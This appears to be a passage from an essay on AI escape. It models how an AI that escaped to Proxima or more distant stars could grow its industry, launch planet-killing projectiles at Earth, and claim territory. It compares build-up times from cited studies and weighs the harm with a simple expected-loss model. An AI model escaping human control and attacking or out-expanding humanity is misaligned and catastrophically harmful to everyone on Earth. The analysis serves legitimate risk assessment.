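Suppose the AI instead sends a probe to Proxima at 0.5c. The trip takes 8.5 years. The AI then builds for T years and launches a projectile at 0.9c, which takes 4.7 years to reach Earth. The earliest impact comes about 13 + T years after departure. If the AI settles 100 light-years away, the probe takes 200 years and the projectile 111, so the earliest impact comes 311 + T years after departure. Each additional light-year adds 3.1 years.

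If the AI carried heavy machinery, it would need a slower probe, which would greatly delay the first impact. At 0.1c, the first impact comes after 47 + T years if the AI strikes from Proxima and 1,111 + T years if it strikes from 100 light-years away. Earth would also get more warning at the greater distance, because light from the launch would arrive 11 years before the projectile, compared with 172 days from Proxima.

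For Proxima, then, the AI's build-up time, T, matters more than distance unless the AI can build very fast. T is the time its industry takes to reach three gigawatts and then double 24 times, by which point it can use a laser to launch a projectile as destructive as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

Armstrong and Sandberg allow for a collector weighing almost four kilograms per square metre, but think a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick is more likely. A square kilometre of collector would therefore weigh between eight and 3,900 tonnes. A 30-gram seed would have to double its mass 18 to 27 times to build that much, while a 500-tonne seed would need at most three doublings.

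### How long the building might take

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate how long it would take to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm. Besides the five-year delay between mining and power, they assume that a tenth of the available energy goes into launching material off the planet and that half of Mercury's mass is usable. On those assumptions, machines take the whole planet apart in 31 years, mostly in the last four. Each load of collectors yields far more energy than its launch used, so the energy supply doubles about every eight months once growth is steady. It would pass the 24 doublings after roughly 18 years, including the first five, when no new collectors arrive.

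Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes a newer estimate using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If machines did all the work and every industry kept its 2017 methods, output could double about once a year, or in somewhat under two years with construction delays. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years. Binder assumes no new technology, so a superintelligence could probably double output faster. But the tables describe a complete economy on a planet with air, water and concentrated ores, and a new colony on an asteroid would have none of these.

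Some organisms can grow much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in less than 48 hours, and considers a robot population that doubles within months a serious possibility. If a 30-gram seed grew as fast as duckweed, even 27 extra doublings would take less than two months. But the seed would have to grow on bare rock, which neither duckweed nor an acorn has to do.

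Studies of industry on other worlds are more cautious about whether it could do without Earth. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, expects about 50 doublings from the first factory to a Dyson swarm, and a large colony within two decades if each doubling takes less than a year. But people would run this factory, on site or by remote control, and Earth would supply its most complicated machines. An escaped AI would need a factory that works without this help, which Shubov warns might take the resources of a civilisation that already fills the solar system.

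Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, propose building an independent lunar industry in steps. Earth would land 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. The first machines would build cruder ones, comparable to the technology of the 1700s, and each generation would improve on the last until the industry could make its own computer chips. By then it would weigh 156 tonnes and have 60 humanoid robots. That is a 13-fold increase, or one doubling every 5.4 years, although growth would speed up afterwards. An AI at Proxima would know how to follow the same steps but would receive no shipments of chips along the way.

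The table converts these figures to years after the AI's departure at 0.5c, applying each doubling time to 24 doublings from three gigawatts. It includes Freitas's factory and the present growth of robot production, which Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts at one doubling about every three years.

| Basis for the estimate | Doubling time | T | First impact from Proxima | First impact from 100 light-years |
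|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury model | 8 months | 18 years | year 31 | year 329 |
| Binder, 2017 American methods | 1 year | 24 years | year 37 | year 335 |
| Binder, without fossil fuels | 2 years | 48 years | year 61 | year 359 |
| Epoch AI, present robot production | 3 years | 72 years | year 85 | year 383 |
| Metzger and colleagues, first 20 years | 5.4 years | 130 years | year 143 | year 441 |
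| Freitas's factory | 500 years | 12,000 years | about year 12,000 | about year 12,300 |

Some engineers doubt that any of these rows applies. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, argues that writers skip the hardest part when they say a probe "mines local material and builds a copy". An asteroid lacks the gravity, water and air that people use to concentrate ore on Earth. Smelting metal takes a furnace with a heat-resistant lining, and making the lining takes another furnace. A 1980 NASA study assumed that a factory could make 90 to 96 percent of its own parts, but the rest includes chips, precision bearings, sensors and wire insulation, which are the hardest to make. Marinko suspects that a seed factory able to make everything might be too heavy to launch.

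Readers of the article offered partial answers, for example that some asteroids contain organic compounds that could be made into insulation. One reader, who knew a researcher working on furnace linings, thought that problem would take a decade or two to solve, and Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026) accepts this as a fair estimate. If people or AIs solve it on Earth before the AI escapes, it adds nothing to T. If the AI has to solve it at Proxima, with whatever laboratory fits in its seed, T grows by at least that long. If nobody can solve it, the AI never builds a weapon there.

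### What Earth could do in the same years

Without AI comparable to the one that escaped, Earth might keep growing at roughly its present pace. Epoch AI expects a shortage of precision gears to limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, 30 times the present number, until suppliers expand. In the 37 years before an AI that doubled yearly could strike from Proxima, robot production would double about 12 times. Space agencies can build a telescope in a decade or two, so a few well-placed observatories are realistic within those 37 years. Permanent settlements are less realistic, because Korhonen thinks even the first would take 100 to 200 years. If the AI had gone 100 light-years away, people would have time for Korhonen's settlements but not for backups around the solar system, for which Wiblin allows a thousand years.

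People could go faster if they chose to. Metzger and colleagues think the lunar industry could have millions of times the capacity of American industry a few decades after its first 20 years. Their plan needs robots about as clever as a monkey, rather than superintelligence, to make the industry self-supporting. If the work started on the day of the escape, it might be finished before the later dates in the Proxima column but not before the earliest. They did not work out the cost of developing the technology.

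If Earth had comparable AI, it would start far ahead. Humanity already uses about 6,000 times as much power as the AI's first three gigawatts, a lead of more than 12 doublings. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years after full automation, then again in two, so Earth could add two or three doublings during an 8.5-year flight. Its lead would then be about 30,000-fold when the probe landed.

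Much of that growth would have to move off the planet. After about six doublings of humanity's present energy use, the waste heat would warm Earth by roughly 2 °C, about as much as a 1 percent brighter Sun would. The lead gives no protection while it stays on one planet, so safety depends on how much of it goes into telescopes, lasers and scattered habitats before the first impact is possible. The AI would see some of this work after a four-year delay and might decide to strike before it was finished.

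People could also race the AI to other stars. If it leaves at 0.5c and people launch probes at 0.9c after a delay of s years, the probes overtake it 1.125 × s light-years from the Sun. For a 30-year delay, that distance is 34 light-years, and roughly 600 stars lie within it. For a century's delay, it is 112 light-years, with more than 20,000 stars. People would reach stars beyond that distance first, unless the AI's colonies had launched faster probes. If a colony's power doubled every year, it could launch such probes about four years after reaching three gigawatts.

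Giving people's probes better aims need not make them much slower. On the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Shulman imagined a race between settlers who want to create happy lives and "Locusts" who want only to spread. Instructions to build good lives later would add so little to a probe's memory that, in Shulman's example, the first group would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year over ten billion light-years. Launching late would set either group back much further.

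### Distant stars and other galaxies

At greater distances, travel time makes up nearly all of the delay. From 1,000 light-years away, the first impact would come after about 3,100 years, whether T was 20 years or 70. By then people would have had a hundred generations to spread out.

Between galaxies, the delays are longer than any species is likely to last unchanged. In *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), Millidge describes probes travelling at 0.9c, each with a payload of about a tonne behind 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and other equipment. So many would fail that a civilisation might have to send 100 or 1,000 to each galaxy. A probe that survived would take a few million to tens of millions of years to bring its galaxy under control. At that speed, an AI would take 2.8 million years to reach Andromeda, and even a beam from the first star it settled would take another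 2.5 million to come back.

An AI that settled far enough away could never hurt anyone in the Milky Way, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away from us. Millidge estimates that a probe travelling at 0.9c could reach galaxies at most about 15 billion light-years away. A probe that lands more than about half that far away can never get a signal home, and a beam or projectile couldn't reach us either, since neither is faster than a signal. About seven-eighths of the reachable volume lies beyond that halfway line.

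An escaped AI would still take territory. Millidge estimates that one to ten billion galaxies could be reached, and that the expansion of the universe puts about one a year out of reach. Waiting a century to make AI safe would therefore lose about 100 galaxies, whereas a rival that reached half of all these galaxies first would take at least 500 million. Shulman thinks an even split of the reachable universe could be half as good as having all of it.

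### Adding up the harm

A simple model puts the lost stars and the danger to Earth on one scale:

H = w × S × P + N × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ]

The first term covers lost territory. S is the number of stars the AI takes that people would otherwise have settled, P is how many people each could support, and w is how much one of those possible lives counts compared with the life of someone alive now. The second term covers the danger of attack. N is the number of people an attack would kill, a is the yearly chance of an attack, and n is the number of years between the first possible impact and the year when Earth stops being vulnerable. The bracket gives the chance of at least one attack in those years. Adding up the yearly chances instead would count the destruction of Earth more than once.

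The numbers in the next table are invented, except for the dates of first impact, which come from Binder's yearly doubling, and P, which is Bostrom's ten billion people per star. The two sets differ only in distance.

| | Set A: Proxima | Set B: 100 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| First possible impact | year 37 | year 335 |
| Earth stops being vulnerable | year 200 | year 200 |
| Vulnerable years (n) | 163 | 0 |
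| Yearly chance of attack (a) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| People killed (N) | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Stars lost (S) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Weight of a possible life (w) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| **Harm from lost territory** | 0.1 billion lives | 0.1 billion lives |
| **Expected harm from attack** | 2.2 billion lives | 0 |

In set A, the danger of attack is about 22 times as large as the loss of territory. In set B, Earth is safe before the first projectile can arrive, so the only loss is territory. The result for set A depends heavily on w: if a possible future life counts for more than about 1/4,500 of a present one, lost territory is the larger loss even when the AI is at Proxima. Someone who gives possible lives full weight would put the loss of territory at ten trillion lives, more than the expected loss from any realistic chance of attack.

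The two terms also move in opposite directions. People who never leave Earth lose no territory, since they would not have used the stars, but they remain vulnerable for as long as the AI lasts. People who spread quickly have the most stars to lose but the fewest years of danger. The model understates their danger by treating Earth as safe once people have dispersed. Distant habitats would save the species, but if most people still lived on Earth, a projectile would kill most people.

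The weakest assumption is that the chance of attack stays the same every year. Nobody knows whether the AI would want to attack, but that is a single unknown, not a new chance each year. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that the AI is hostile and attacks with a probability of 5 percent a year, and a 96 percent chance that it never would. The chance of attack in the first year is still 0.2 percent, but over 163 years it comes to 4 percent, instead of the 28 percent that a constant yearly chance gives. The expected harm from attack in set A falls from 2.2 billion lives to 0.3 billion, only about three times the loss of territory. Each decade without an attack would also be evidence that the AI was not going to attack, at least until Earth's dispersal gave it a deadline.
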